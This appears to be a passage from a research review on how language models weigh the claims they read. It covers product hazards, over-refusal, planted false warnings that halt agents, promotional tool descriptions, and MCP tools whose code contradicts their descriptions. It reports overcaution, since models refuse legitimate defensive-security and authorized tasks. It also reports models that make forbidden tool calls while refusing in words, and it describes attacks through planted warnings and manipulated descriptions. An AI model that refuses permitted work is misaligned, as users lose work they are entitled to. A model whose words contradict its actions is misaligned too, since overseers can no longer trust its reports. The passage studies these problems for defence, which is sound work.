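GPT-5.2 without reasoning seems best at detecting false definitions because it rejected most definitions, including 83.7% of the correct ones. It was only 1.15 times as likely to reject a false definition as a true one, so its rejection is very weak evidence that a definition is false. Its acceptance is stronger evidence that a definition is true, because it accepted true definitions about four times as often as false ones.

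For each of the six models, Ejaz and colleagues read 50 rejections of correct definitions. For five of the models, 86% to 98% of these rejections rested on misreadings or invented faults, much like the signs of forgery that Gemini 3 described to Karpathy. In 62% of the sampled rejections from the sixth, GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the criticism was coherent but held the definition to too strict a standard.

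The prompt probably made the task harder than necessary, because it gave the definition without the term. For instance, the standard describes a hyperparameter as a variable that sets a neural network's structure and its training. The same text would be a bad definition of a neuron, so a reader who doesn't know which word it defines could reasonably reject it. Opus 4.6 caught 83.2% of the word replacements but only 48.4% of the deletions. Some of the missed deletions may be excusable, because many of the shortened definitions were still true, only less specific. Sometimes the model supplied the missing words in its own explanation and then accepted the text.

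The terms were established, so the models had probably seen them in training. Unfamiliarity therefore can't explain most of the rejections, and the test doesn't show how the models would treat a correct definition of a new term. Repeating the test with the term included would show how much of the bias came from the wording of the question.

### Why general suspicion is no remedy

Making a model more suspicious of everything it reads leads it to accept fewer false descriptions but reject more true ones. *Beyond Belief* (2026) measures separately how well a model tells true claims from false ones and how readily it accepts claims in general. The first measure is the chance that the model rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.672. Several interventions meant to protect it from misinformation changed that score by less than 0.005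 but made the model more reluctant to accept any claim, by about 0.3 on a standard scale. An unrelated message had much the same effect.

In the usual statistical model of such judgments, a reader with Llama's ability and no initial leaning accepts 62% of true claims and 38% of false ones. A shift of 0.3 lowers these rates to 51% and 27%, so the reader rejects about as many additional true claims as false ones. Some interventions did better. A plain warning raised Gemma 2 27B's score by 0.061, and an instruction to be skeptical raised GPT-OSS-20B's by 0.094. But one set of generated examples lowered Gemma's score by 0.072, so a developer can't assume a warning that helps one model will help another.

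Training models not to give in to users can also make them reject correct information. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) took 1,000 questions that models had answered incorrectly and added the right answer as a tentative suggestion from the user. Models fine-tuned to resist such suggestions accepted the correction only 27.4% to 46.7% of the time. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models that defer less to users also tend to use less information from sources described as reliable. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) suggests this is because giving in to pressure and responding to evidence partly depend on the same neurons and attention heads, though the overlap varies between models and tasks.

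A more selective check can help models reject fewer true claims. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 math problems with right or wrong hints. A procedure that examined the reasoning behind the hints blocked all the wrong ones and accepted 88% of the right ones. Rejecting the other 12% mostly led to extra computation, because the model could solve the problems on its own. But a model that rejects a true description of a new phone can't work out the phone's battery life on its own.

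## Judging danger from a description

A model that accepts a description as true may still have to judge whether the thing described is dangerous. It can go by the wording, reacting to names and phrases that appeared alongside hazards in its training data. It can also go by the mechanism, working out what the thing would do from its parts, fuel or actions. For familiar products, both methods usually give the same answer, because people have already written warnings about them in recognizable words. A product that came out last month has no such warnings yet, so a model that relies on wording depends mostly on words the maker chose.

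### A heater that burns charcoal

The product page for a hypothetical portable heater, the Nookwarm, describes it as safe in closed rooms. According to the page, the heater burns charcoal in a tray and needs no power socket or chimney. The name doesn't suggest danger, and the safety claim is reassuring.

The mechanism leads to the opposite conclusion. Burning charcoal gives off carbon monoxide, which is poisonous. Without a chimney, the gas builds up in the room, and people there may not notice it because it has no smell. A model can work this out without having read about the Nookwarm. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's page *Charcoal* tells consumers never to use charcoal for heat or cooking in enclosed areas such as homes, tents and vans. It also rules out burning charcoal indoors with ventilation, so opening a window would not make the claim about the Nookwarm true.

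The page's two statements deserve different amounts of trust, although they come from the same source. A seller has reason to call a heater safe whether or not it is, so the safety claim has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change a careful reader's estimate of the danger. The seller has little reason to invent a charcoal tray, so the model should accept that the heater burns charcoal and reject the claim that it is safe.

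A model may give the right warning only because it has learned to react to the word "charcoal" near the word "indoors". A better test varies the wording of a description separately from the mechanism it describes.

| Heater | Wording | Carbon monoxide danger in a closed room |
|---|---|---|
| Nookwarm, burns charcoal | Reassuring | Yes |
| Nookwarm, electric | Reassuring | No |
| Firebomb, burns charcoal | Alarming | Yes |
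| Firebomb, electric | Alarming | No |

A model that judged danger only by the name would be wrong about the charcoal Nookwarm and the electric Firebomb. It would be right about the other two, so a test without the mismatched cases would not reveal the problem.

Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, built a test of this kind from 150 groups of four requests. Each request joins a background sentence, which sounds either risky or innocent, to a question whose answer would be either harmful or harmless. They give "How to kill a Python process?" as an example of a harmless question that models often refuse because of one word. (It means stopping a running program.)

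Among the 12 models tested, those that refused more of the harmful questions with innocent backgrounds generally also refused more of the harmless questions with risky backgrounds. Llama 3 8B answered only 17.9% of the harmful questions but refused 64.6% of the harmless ones. Gemma 3 12B answered 68.6% of the harmful questions and refused 18.5% of the harmless ones. Every model had an error rate above 38% for answering harmful questions, refusing harmless ones, or both.

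Consequences influenced the models' answers, though far too weakly, so "consequence-blindness", Wu and colleagues' name for the cause, seems too strong. A model that judged questions only by their wording would answer more of the harmful questions with innocent backgrounds than of the harmless questions with risky ones. All 12 models instead answered more of the harmless questions. Llama 3 8B, for instance, answered 35.4% of the harmless questions and 17.9% of the harmful ones. Some refusals may also have been sensible, because the background sentence could indicate why the user wanted the answer.

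Training a model to reason before it answers didn't reliably help. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B refused 57.5% of the harmless questions, compared with 38.2% for the ordinary version. A reasoning model built on Llama 8B refused only 8.7% of the harmless questions, but it also answered 83.8% of the harmful ones.

### Hazards the user doesn't ask about

Someone who has bought a Nookwarm may ask only how long a tray of charcoal lasts. Refusing to answer would be little use, because the buyer would still not know about the carbon monoxide. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) makes the same point about refusals. It uses a test called SAGE-Eval, which requires a model to raise the danger unprompted. The test covers 104 safety facts from health, safety and regulatory sources, and its questions are only loosely related to those facts.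 One fact in the paper is that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes, so a model asked about a toddler's lunch would have to mention this.

Even strong models miss many hazards of this kind. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) tested models on images and text in which the danger lay in the consequences rather than in harmful intent. Gemini 3 Pro completely failed to recognize the hazard in 29.7% of cases. When the prompt included a written safety policy for the relevant category of risk, most models' failure rates fell by at least 20%, and Gemma 3 12B missed only 2.9% of the hazards. This fairly small model evidently had enough knowledge to recognize nearly all of them with that hint. The user of a new product usually can't supply the hint, because choosing the right policy requires knowing roughly what could go wrong.

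### The same voltage on two circuit boards

General knowledge is enough to recognize that a charcoal heater is dangerous, but other hazards depend on a number found only in the manufacturer's documents. The Arduino Due, a small circuit board for building electronic devices, accepts 6 to 16 volts, while the Arduino MKR WiFi 1010 accepts at most 5.5 volts. A 9-volt supply is therefore fine for the Due but too much for the MKR. Yang, Wang and Liu report in *BoardSafety* (2026) that Gemma 3 12B called both connections safe even though both limits were in its context.

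One study used manufacturers' documents to write 298 scenarios and tested whether six open models, with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters, could classify each setup as safe, unsafe or impossible to judge from the information given. Answering "unsafe" every time would have scored 48.3%. The models averaged 40.8% without the documented limits and 51.4% with them. Gemma 3 12B scored highest, at 69.1%, when given the limits and instructions to reason in four steps.

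Adding both the limits and the four steps cut the average share of unsafe setups that the six models called safe from 66.3% to 24.7%. It also raised the average share of safe setups that they called unsafe from 35.4% to 48.2%, so some of the improvement was only greater caution.

Gemma 3 12B judged both setups correctly in 11 of 16 pairs that differed only in the board, but in only 4 of 15 pairs where a value was just below a limit in one setup and just above it in the other. When a scenario left out the deciding number, the model detected the omission in 8 of 41 cases. This failure is the most worrying for new products because short product pages often omit such numbers.

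The models' explanations were worse than their verdicts. In a sample of 216 responses graded by a judging model, only 13.4% picked the right limit, compared it correctly with the right quantity and drew the right conclusion. Among responses with a correct verdict, 62.8% got at least one of these steps wrong. All six models were small, and checking a voltage against a limit is simple, so today's leading models would probably score much higher. They might still overlook a missing number.

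### Mustard gas in a clinical trial

A description can also present something dangerous as beneficial and supply evidence for it. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, studied this with a set of altered medical questions called MedCounterFact. They began with 203 questions that experts had already answered by reviewing clinical trials. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another, and comes with reports of the trials. The researchers then replaced the name of the treatment throughout the question and the reports, and left everything else unchanged. They used four kinds of replacement:

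- a made-up word, such as "blirbex"
- a real treatment, usually for some other condition, such as insulin
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball
- a poison or illegal drug, such as mustard gas or heroin

GPT-5-mini, which made the replacements, refused to write three of the toxic versions, leaving 809 items. Nine models then answered the questions, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They could choose "uncertain" if the evidence seemed unreliable.

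When given the trial reports, the models mostly gave the answers that had been correct for the original treatments, and they chose "uncertain" less often than they did without the reports. Telling them to be skeptical helped only a little. Even then, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers was more than 13 percentage points higher on average for the replacements than for the real treatments. Neither model size nor extra medical training made a clear difference.

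The models' written reasoning seldom mentioned a problem. When they had the trial reports, up to 80% of their outputs about toxic substances showed no sign that anything was odd. Without the reports, the models openly recognized a problem in mostly under 20% of outputs, and with the reports they largely stopped doing so. Sometimes a model explained the oddity away, as when one suggested that "SIM card" might refer to a flat and possibly absorbable material.

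Some of this behavior is reasonable. The questions ask what the studies found, and a model can report that correctly without recommending heroin to anyone. A frightening name also doesn't rule out a medical use, since doctors treat one form of leukemia with arsenic trioxide and developed early chemotherapy from chemical relatives of mustard gas. And a new drug's name looks much like "blirbex" to a model that has never seen it, so accepting trial evidence about blirbex is reasonable. But the models treated bowling balls and mustard gas in much the same way. This is hard to defend because they knew what a bowling ball was, whereas models that elaborate on an invented disease in a patient's notes have no knowledge to check it against.

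Mo and colleagues ask when a model should stop being faithful to its context. They accept that models should usually follow the documents they receive, but want them to question improbable evidence, as a healthcare provider would. They don't propose a general rule for when to do this, and they conclude that current models set no limit at all. In many cases, a model could do both by reporting what the trials found and adding that the substance is a poison. The models could have done this in their free-text answers, but they rarely expressed any doubt.

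The researchers tracked how Qwen2.5-7B internally represented the word "toaster" through a set of altered reports. They trained a probe to tell everyday objects from medical treatments, then applied it each time the word appeared. After about six mentions, the probe consistently classified the toaster as a treatment. Scattering the word through random sentences from other trials did not have this effect, so medical language alone was not the cause.

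Mo and colleagues interpret the change as the evidence overriding the model's prior knowledge of toasters. The probe may instead have tracked the word's role in the text, where the toaster is the treatment, just as other probes have tracked the role a model is playing in a conversation. The analysis covers only one word in one small model, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

In another small model, OLMo 3 7B, adding the reports almost eliminated the probability of "uncertain" before the model had written anything, so its acceptance of the evidence didn't depend on reasoning it wrote out. The researchers tried two remedies in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with limited success. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash flag implausible evidence, and separately had each model answer from memory before considering the reports. Both remedies made the models more likely to detect the problem and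 slightly more uncertain, but the models still tended to follow the evidence, even when told in the prompt what was wrong with it.

### Permitted tasks that look dangerous

An agent has to judge whether an action is allowed as well as whether it is harmful, and it may learn the deciding facts only partway through a task. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 groups of four tasks. The tasks in a group use the same tools and similar steps, but differ in whether they look risky and whether the agent has permission to do them. The table shows results for the two kinds of task whose appearance is misleading.

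| Model | Risky-looking, authorized: completed (%) | Routine-looking, forbidden: handled safely (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7 | 99.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4 | 99.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7 | 99.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1 | 97.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2 | 66.4 |

GPT-5.5 almost never carried out forbidden tasks that looked routine, so it clearly did not go by wording alone. But alarming appearances seem to have misled it often. It handled 65.9% of tasks correctly across all four kinds, but completed only 28.7% of the authorized tasks that looked risky. In 16 of the 17 systems tested (14 models and three complete agent programs), the most common failure within a group of tasks was to get only the authorized task that looked risky wrong.

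Comparing the two versions of Qwen suggests that caution, more than lack of skill, caused the unfinished tasks. The "uncensored" version completed 90.2% of the risky-looking authorized tasks, so the ordinary version was probably capable of most of them. The uncensored version also carried out many more forbidden actions.

The researchers then trained a smaller model to revise an agent's reasoning just before each action, using what the agent had learned so far. Across the ten systems tested, this raised completion of authorized tasks that looked risky by an average of 18.2 percentage points, and safe handling of forbidden tasks that looked routine by 5.4 points. GPT-5.5's completion rate doubled to 57.8%, and it handled the routine-looking forbidden tasks no less safely, but its safety score across all four kinds of task fell from 99.4% to 95.5%.

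A general warning usually reduces one error but increases the other, whereas this method reduced both in most of the systems. The gains may be smaller in real work, because the smaller model had trained on tasks built in the same way as the test and a language model simulated the tools' responses.

In an older set of conversations, models were also too cautious with people defending computer networks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 conversations from a US competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024, so the refusal rates are weak evidence about current models.

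The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained security-sensitive words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of those that didn't. Refusals here include vague answers that avoided useful detail. The models refused most often when asked to help make a system harder to attack (43.8%), followed by malware analysis (34.3%). They refused no requests to analyze logs, a task that shares little vocabulary with attacks.

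The sensitive words can't account for most of the refusals. The overall refusal rate of 12.2% implies that only about 5% of the requests contained such words, and that roughly 250 of the 291 refusals were for requests without them. In Campbell and colleagues' analysis, a classifier that used a numerical representation of each request's overall meaning predicted refusals well (0.83, where guessing scores 0.5), while one that used only the sensitive words and claims of permission scored 0.57. The models seem to have reacted to a request's overall resemblance to an attack, which is subtler than matching words but still isn't reasoning about what their help would do.

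Saying that the work was authorized made refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned permission or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed those statements from the refused requests, the rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with people trying to trick them. If attackers claim permission more often than defenders do, the claim is evidence of an attack, but that would be a poor assumption at a competition for defenders. The paper also reports a 50% refusal rate for requests that contained both sensitive words and a claim of permission, but this figure appears to be based on only about ten conversations.

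### False warnings

A poisoned tool description can make an agent do something harmful. If models react too strongly to signs of danger, an attacker can also stop an agent from doing useful work by planting a false warning. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested this on 51 pairs of office tasks. The tasks in each pair were the same, except that in one, a document or record also contained a notice from an unverified outside source saying the work must stop. The official records showed no such restriction, so the agent should have checked them and carried on.

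In 9.8% of pairs, Gemini 3 Flash with an ordinary prompt completed the clean task but not the one with the false warning. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 21.6% of pairs and GPT-5.4 in 27.5%. When Xiao added an instruction to put caution first, the rates rose to 86.3% for Gemini, 64.7% for DeepSeek and 41.2% for GPT-5.4. Gemini still completed 96% of the clean tasks, so a test without false warnings would have made the extra caution look harmless.

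Much of Gemini's change came from following the new instruction, which told agents to stop at any sign of risk. In some jobs, stopping to ask the user by mistake also does fairly little harm. But the result shows that when anyone can write a warning, such an instruction lets the least trustworthy text in the context determine whether the work gets done.

Xiao instead labeled each source by how much the agent should trust it, and told agents to confirm a warning against official records or the content itself before stopping. The table gives the percentage of tasks with false warnings that the agents completed.

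| Tasks and model | Ordinary prompt | Caution first | Check the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document analysis (15 tasks), DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80 | 27 | 100 |
| Document analysis, GPT-5.4 | 67 | 33 | 73 |
| Document analysis, Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 13 | 100 |
| Publishing (16 tasks), DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69 | 19 | 75 |
| Publishing, GPT-5.4 | 50 | 31 | 38 |
| Publishing, Gemini 3 Flash | 81 | 38 | 75 |

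Telling the models to check the source always worked better than telling them to put caution first. Compared with the ordinary prompt, it helped DeepSeek in both settings but GPT-5.4 only in document analysis. GPT-5.4 and Gemini did slightly worse with it on the publishing tasks. The small differences may be chance, because there were few tasks and each was run only once.

Forging the trust labels changed little in document analysis. Agents still stopped in at most 20% of cases, apparently because they compared the warning with the official records. On the publishing tasks, forged labels raised Gemini's stopping rate from 25% to 38%. When Xiao altered the official records, agents stopped in at least 93% of the document tasks. Stopping was correct given the altered records, so the method can be no more reliable than the records. The experiment also began with correct labels, which a real application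 would have to obtain.

A warning from an untrusted source can also be true. In seven publishing tasks that contained real confidential content, GPT-5.4 disclosed it three times with source checking and twice without. Gemini disclosed it once with checking and four times without. These numbers are too small to show whether source checking makes disclosure more or less likely.

Xiao also described the same restriction in two ways, once as an explicit warning and once as plain facts about a lawsuit. In seven document tasks, DeepSeek stopped every time it read the warning and never when it read the facts. GPT-5.4 stopped 95% of the time with the warning and 48% with the facts. But the difference vanished for DeepSeek on the publishing tasks and reversed for Gemini, which weakens the evidence that the models were responding to the wording. The warning also told the agent what not to do, while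 the agent had to infer this from the plain facts, so the two versions differed in more than tone.

### From refusing in words to acting with tools

A model might tell its user that a charcoal heater is unsafe in a bedroom, then order one when it has a shopping tool. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), Cartagena and Teixeira looked for this kind of contradiction in six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six sometimes made a forbidden tool call and then refused the harmful request in their final message. Even when the instructions told the models to verify permission first, they did this 219 times, or in roughly one in twenty harmful requests.

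Two studies from the fall of 2026 measured more directly whether models that refuse harmful requests in chat also refuse them when they have tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 384 harmful requests in plain chat, then on matching requests with tools available.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat (%) | Of those, unsafe tool call when tools were available (%) |
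|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3 | 51.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5 | 28.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0 | 22.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3 | 13.2 |
| Command R 7B | 66.7 | 9.8 |

Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, yet Qwen was more than twice as likely to act on a request it had refused. Command R's figure was low, but it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Adding safety reminders to the instructions helped all five models, but unevenly. Gemma's rate fell from 25% with neutral instructions to 3% with the reminders, while Qwen's fell from 63% to 39%.

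The requests with tools also named the tools, so this study can't separate the effect of having tools from that of the new wording. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, came closer by keeping the harmful request the same and changing the setting in stages. All eight open models they tested refused less often when explicitly told to use the tools than in plain chat, with drops of 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 94.1% to 9.6%. Telling a model that it was an agent, without showing it any tools, made little difference. Showing it the tools while asking for an answer in ordinary prose accounted for 35% to 88% of the total drop, or 23% to 62% when the researchers also removed a conflicting instruction to make tool calls.

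Rodríguez and colleagues found that the models still recognized harmful requests when they had tools, but a request had to appear more harmful before they refused it. A probe trained on the models' activations in chat could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones with tools present, scoring 0.76 to 0.91, where guessing would score 0.5. In chat, the models refused even requests that the probe rated as only mildly harmful, but with tools they refused only those it rated much higher.

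Gupta and colleagues also found an internal signal linked to refusal. In four of their five models, this signal was weaker when the model had tools than in chat. Raising it to its chat level prevented only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models. It prevented 90% in Gemma, but almost entirely by stopping the model from calling any tool.

Neither study tested the leading closed models, and Rodríguez and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could. They also judged refusal differently in chat and with tools, which may account for part of the gap. In AgentBoundary, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 handled more than 99% of the routine-looking forbidden tasks safely with tools available, so the strongest models may now lose much less caution when they act. The same two models also left most of the risky-looking authorized tasks unfinished.

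## How agents use tool descriptions, and how often the descriptions are wrong

An agent often has to choose between several tools that do the same job. A user who connects an assistant to three office servers, for example, may give it three ways to send an email. The model never sees the tools' code, so a better description can lead it to choose a worse-built tool.

### One function, two descriptions

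In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models choose between two tools that did the same thing, one with its original description and one with an edited description. Some edits added useful information, such as a usage example. Others added only praise or reassurance, such as claims that the tool was the best choice for the job, that its developers actively maintained it, or that many people relied on it. With several edits combined, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool 12.19 times as often as the original, and Qwen2.5-7B used it 11.22 times as often.

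Praise in a tool's description deserves almost no weight, because the tool's maker has an interest in making it sound good. An example of how to use the tool deserves more weight, because writing a correct one takes some knowledge of the tool. The example also helps the model fill in the inputs.

*BiasBusters* (2025), another study of how models choose among equivalent tools, found that promotional wording had little consistent influence. The best predictor of a model's choice was how closely a description matched the request in meaning. This may be compatible with what Faghih and colleagues found, because *BiasBusters* correlated choices with features the descriptions already had, and any praise in them may have been milder than the edits Faghih and colleagues wrote to get a tool chosen. *BiasBusters* also found that extra training on text about one tool made a model choose that tool more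 often, though never in a dominant share of cases. A tool newer than the training cutoff can't have this advantage, so its description may matter more.

Correcting the faults in a tool's description can also make a model more likely to choose that tool. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled ten groups of five real MCP servers with equivalent functions, such as file access or calendars. In each group, they rewrote one server's descriptions to correct errors, explain when to use each tool and remove clutter, while keeping the length similar. GPT-4o-mini, the only model they tested, chose the rewritten server for 72% of requests, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

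A related experiment varied one quality of the descriptions at a time. Making a description more accurate raised the tool's selection rate from 7.1% to 15.9%. But GPT-4o-mini never saw the code, so it could not have checked which descriptions were accurate. It must have responded to something visible in the text, probably the more specific explanations of the inputs. A false description with equally specific details might have raised the rate just as much.

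### What newer models respond to

*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) reports a more controlled test, run in August and September 2026 on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. Li, Qiao and Gao had noticed that tools with the same name and purpose often take different inputs. Among 169 tools named send_email, they counted 78 different sets of inputs.

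Each test offered a model two, three or five tools that could all handle the request. The tools differed in only one respect: the server's name, the tool's name, the explanatory text or the input schema. The researchers rotated the order of the tools and fitted a conditional logit model, a standard way to analyze choices from a list:

chance of choosing tool *i* = exp(β*x*ᵢ + γᵢ) ÷ sum over all tools *j* of exp(β*x*ⱼ + γⱼ)

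Here *x* is 1 if a tool has the fuller explanatory text, or the more common form of a name or schema, and 0 if it doesn't. The γ terms account for position in the list, and β measures the effect of the wording. If two tools had equally good positions, the odds of choosing the one with *x* = 1 over the one with *x* = 0 would be exp(β) to 1. Among the statistically clear effects, the median β was 3.82 for schemas (odds of about 46 to 1) and 1.48 for server names (about 4 to 1).

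The models usually preferred a tool that listed its inputs separately over one that bundled them into a single object. When the task was to file an issue in a software project, they chose tools with separate inputs 93.3% to 100% of the time. Text that explained the inputs or the results clearly raised selection in 21 of 30 comparisons and clearly lowered it in none.

Tool names had little effect on which tool the models chose, and when only the names differed, the choice often depended on position. With three tools for the issue-filing task, four of the five models chose the first one listed 79% to 96% of the time. The application that merges the tools into one list therefore influences which program runs, even if nobody intended it to.

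Some of the preferences were reasonable guesses. When Li and colleagues renamed an email tool's "to" field "recipient_id", models chose that tool over an otherwise identical one only 1% to 10% of the time. With the name "receiver", they chose it 35% to 51% of the time. An ID sounds like an account number, but the user had supplied an email address. The renamed tool worked just as well, so the guess was wrong. The drop disappeared when both tools had the same explanation of the field.

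A clear requirement from the user could also outweigh a tool's position. When the user asked to copy someone in on an email and only one tool had a field for this, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it came second.

Li and colleagues did not test praise in tool descriptions, so their results don't show whether the edits that worked on GPT-4.1 would still work on newer models. They also turned off step-by-step reasoning or kept it to a minimum, and never ran the tools. An agent that reasons longer, or that can try another tool after a failure, may depend less on the description that led to its first choice.

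### Vague and incomplete descriptions

Many developers give models little information about their tools. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 856 tools on 103 major servers. ("Smell" is programmers' slang for a sign of poor quality that isn't necessarily an error.) Three language models scored each description from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including its statement of purpose, guidance on use, limitations and explanation of inputs. An average score below 3 on any quality counted as a defect. By this standard, 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one defect, and 56% did not state the tool's purpose clearly.

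The 97.1% figure reflects a demanding standard. The guidelines call for at least three or four sentences, so the specification's own example would probably fail, since it is a single phrase about getting the current weather. Some of the requirements also seem to make little difference. When Hasan and colleagues removed the examples from improved descriptions, they found no statistically detectable loss of performance.

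Other omissions do matter. One tool for historical stock prices accepted either a general period or a range of dates, but its description didn't give the exact names of the date inputs or their format. In the researchers' illustration, an agent asked about a single month uses the period option and downloads several years of prices. Adding the names and format to the description fixed the problem without a better model.

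Hasan and colleagues had a model rewrite the descriptions to cover all six qualities, then tested agents on realistic tasks. The success rate rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but the agents took 67.46% more steps, and performance got worse in 16.67% of cases. Shorter versions often worked as well as the full ones, though the best combination of details depended on the model and the kind of task.

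Wang and colleagues looked for 18 kinds of defect in a much larger collection of 10,831 servers. The most common, with 7,894 cases, was a tool having the same name as another tool. But two servers can both offer a read_file tool without either description being wrong, and Li and colleagues found that tool names rarely affected a model's choice. The 3,449 cases in which a description gave an input the wrong meaning are more serious, because they can lead a model to call the right tool incorrectly. In another 3,093 cases, the description left out what the tool returns.

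### Seven ways to get a file search wrong

Shi and colleagues, whose weather tool secretly recorded the cities people looked up, measured how often tool descriptions don't match the code. They count a tool as inconsistent if its claimed and actual functions differ, or if it has any effect that the description doesn't disclose, such as changing a file or transmitting data. If a description warns that a tool may write to the disk but the tool never does, the unnecessary warning doesn't count as an undisclosed effect.

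Shi and colleagues divide inconsistencies into seven subtypes and illustrate each with a tool that is supposed to search for files.

| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Search local files by name | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | Search local files by name | Deletes the named file |
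| Ambiguous function | Process local files | Searches local files by name |
| Heavy use of resources | Search local files by name | Indexes the whole disk before searching |
| Changed state | Search local files by name | Opens the folder to every user of the computer |
| Data leakage | Search local files by name | Sends the search terms to a remote server |

A single rate of inconsistency counts all the subtypes equally, though they differ greatly in seriousness. Deleting a file is worse than failing to search the cloud, and the description "Process local files" is too vague for a model to predict what will happen, but it isn't false.

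Some real tools had descriptions that didn't match their code. A tool described as a weather forecast retrieved exchange rates. A trading tool was described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order, but its code placed the order immediately. Another tool was described as converting PDF files on the user's own machine, but it uploaded them to an outside service.

### Asking the same question in both directions

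Shi and colleagues built a program called DCIChecker to find such cases. It analyzes a server's source code without running the tools. For each tool, it extracts the description a model would see and collects the tool's main code. It then follows calls to other parts of the project up to three levels deep and notes sensitive operations such as network requests.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compares the description with the code twice, using one prompt to check whether they are consistent and another to check whether they are inconsistent. If the two answers conflict, even if only on the subtype, the model uses a third prompt to weigh both explanations and decide.

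The test of this method used 400 real description-code pairs that people had checked by hand. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that were inconsistent, and recall is the share of inconsistent pairs that the method flagged.

| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the pair is consistent | 95.88 | 47.21 |
| Ask whether the pair is inconsistent | 78.80 | 100.00 |
| Ask both, then settle disagreements | 96.00 | 97.46 |

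When asked whether the code and description were consistent, the model missed more than half of the inconsistencies. When asked whether they were inconsistent, it found every inconsistency, but about one in five of the pairs it flagged were actually consistent. The code and descriptions were the same both times, so the difference came from the wording of the question. The model's two answers contradicted each other on 153 of the 400 pairs.

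DCIChecker's recall in practice is probably lower than the reported 97.46%. The 400 pairs in the sample were split evenly between those it had called inconsistent and those it had called consistent, but in the full collection it calls about eight times as many pairs consistent as inconsistent. People found 8 errors among the 200 pairs called inconsistent and 5 among the 200 called consistent. If the same error rates hold throughout the collection, the checker raised about 76 false alarms and missed about 378 real inconsistencies, for a recall of about 83%. This estimate is rough because the sample contained only 5 misses, but it suggests that the published inconsistency rates are more likely too low than too high.

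### One tool in ten, one server in three

Shi and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and found that 1,907 (9.93%) had descriptions inconsistent with their code. However, 2,170 of the tools had no description. Of the 17,030 tools with descriptions, 11.20% were inconsistent, or about 13% after correcting for the checker's estimated errors.

775 servers (35.00%) had at least one inconsistent tool. If a user connected an agent to five servers picked at random from this collection, the chance that at least one had such a tool would be about 88% (1 − 0.65⁵). People don't pick servers at random, so the real risk could be higher or lower.

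The 183 servers with three or more inconsistent tools made up 8.27% of all servers but accounted for 60.30% of the inconsistent tools. Avoiding those servers would still leave 2,031, of which 592 (29%) have one or two inconsistent tools.

Overclaiming was the most common subtype, at 35.40% of cases. Problems with a tool's function made up 75.2% of cases, and undisclosed effects the other 24.8%. Wang and colleagues found that omissions were more common than overclaims. They counted 931 cases in which the description left out behavior that the code had, and 572 in which it included behavior that the code lacked. The two studies used different servers and classified the problems differently, so the overall rate of inconsistency is probably more dependable than the ranking of its subtypes.

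### A random draw from the registry

The figures also depend on which servers the researchers could examine. The official MCP registry, a public catalog of servers, doesn't contain the descriptions that models read. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) collected 72,606 version records for 21,643 servers and found no tool definitions in any of them, because the registry's format has no place for them. To get the descriptions, researchers therefore have to read each server's source code or start the server and request its list of tools.

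Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried to start 400 servers drawn at random from the 7,258 active ones that run on the user's own machine and come from npm, the main store of JavaScript packages. He tried each one once, without repairing it or supplying credentials. Of the 400, 195 (48.8%) started and answered, 150 failed to start properly, 53 needed credentials, and two packages were unavailable. In a hand-picked set of 24 well-known servers, 16 had worked.

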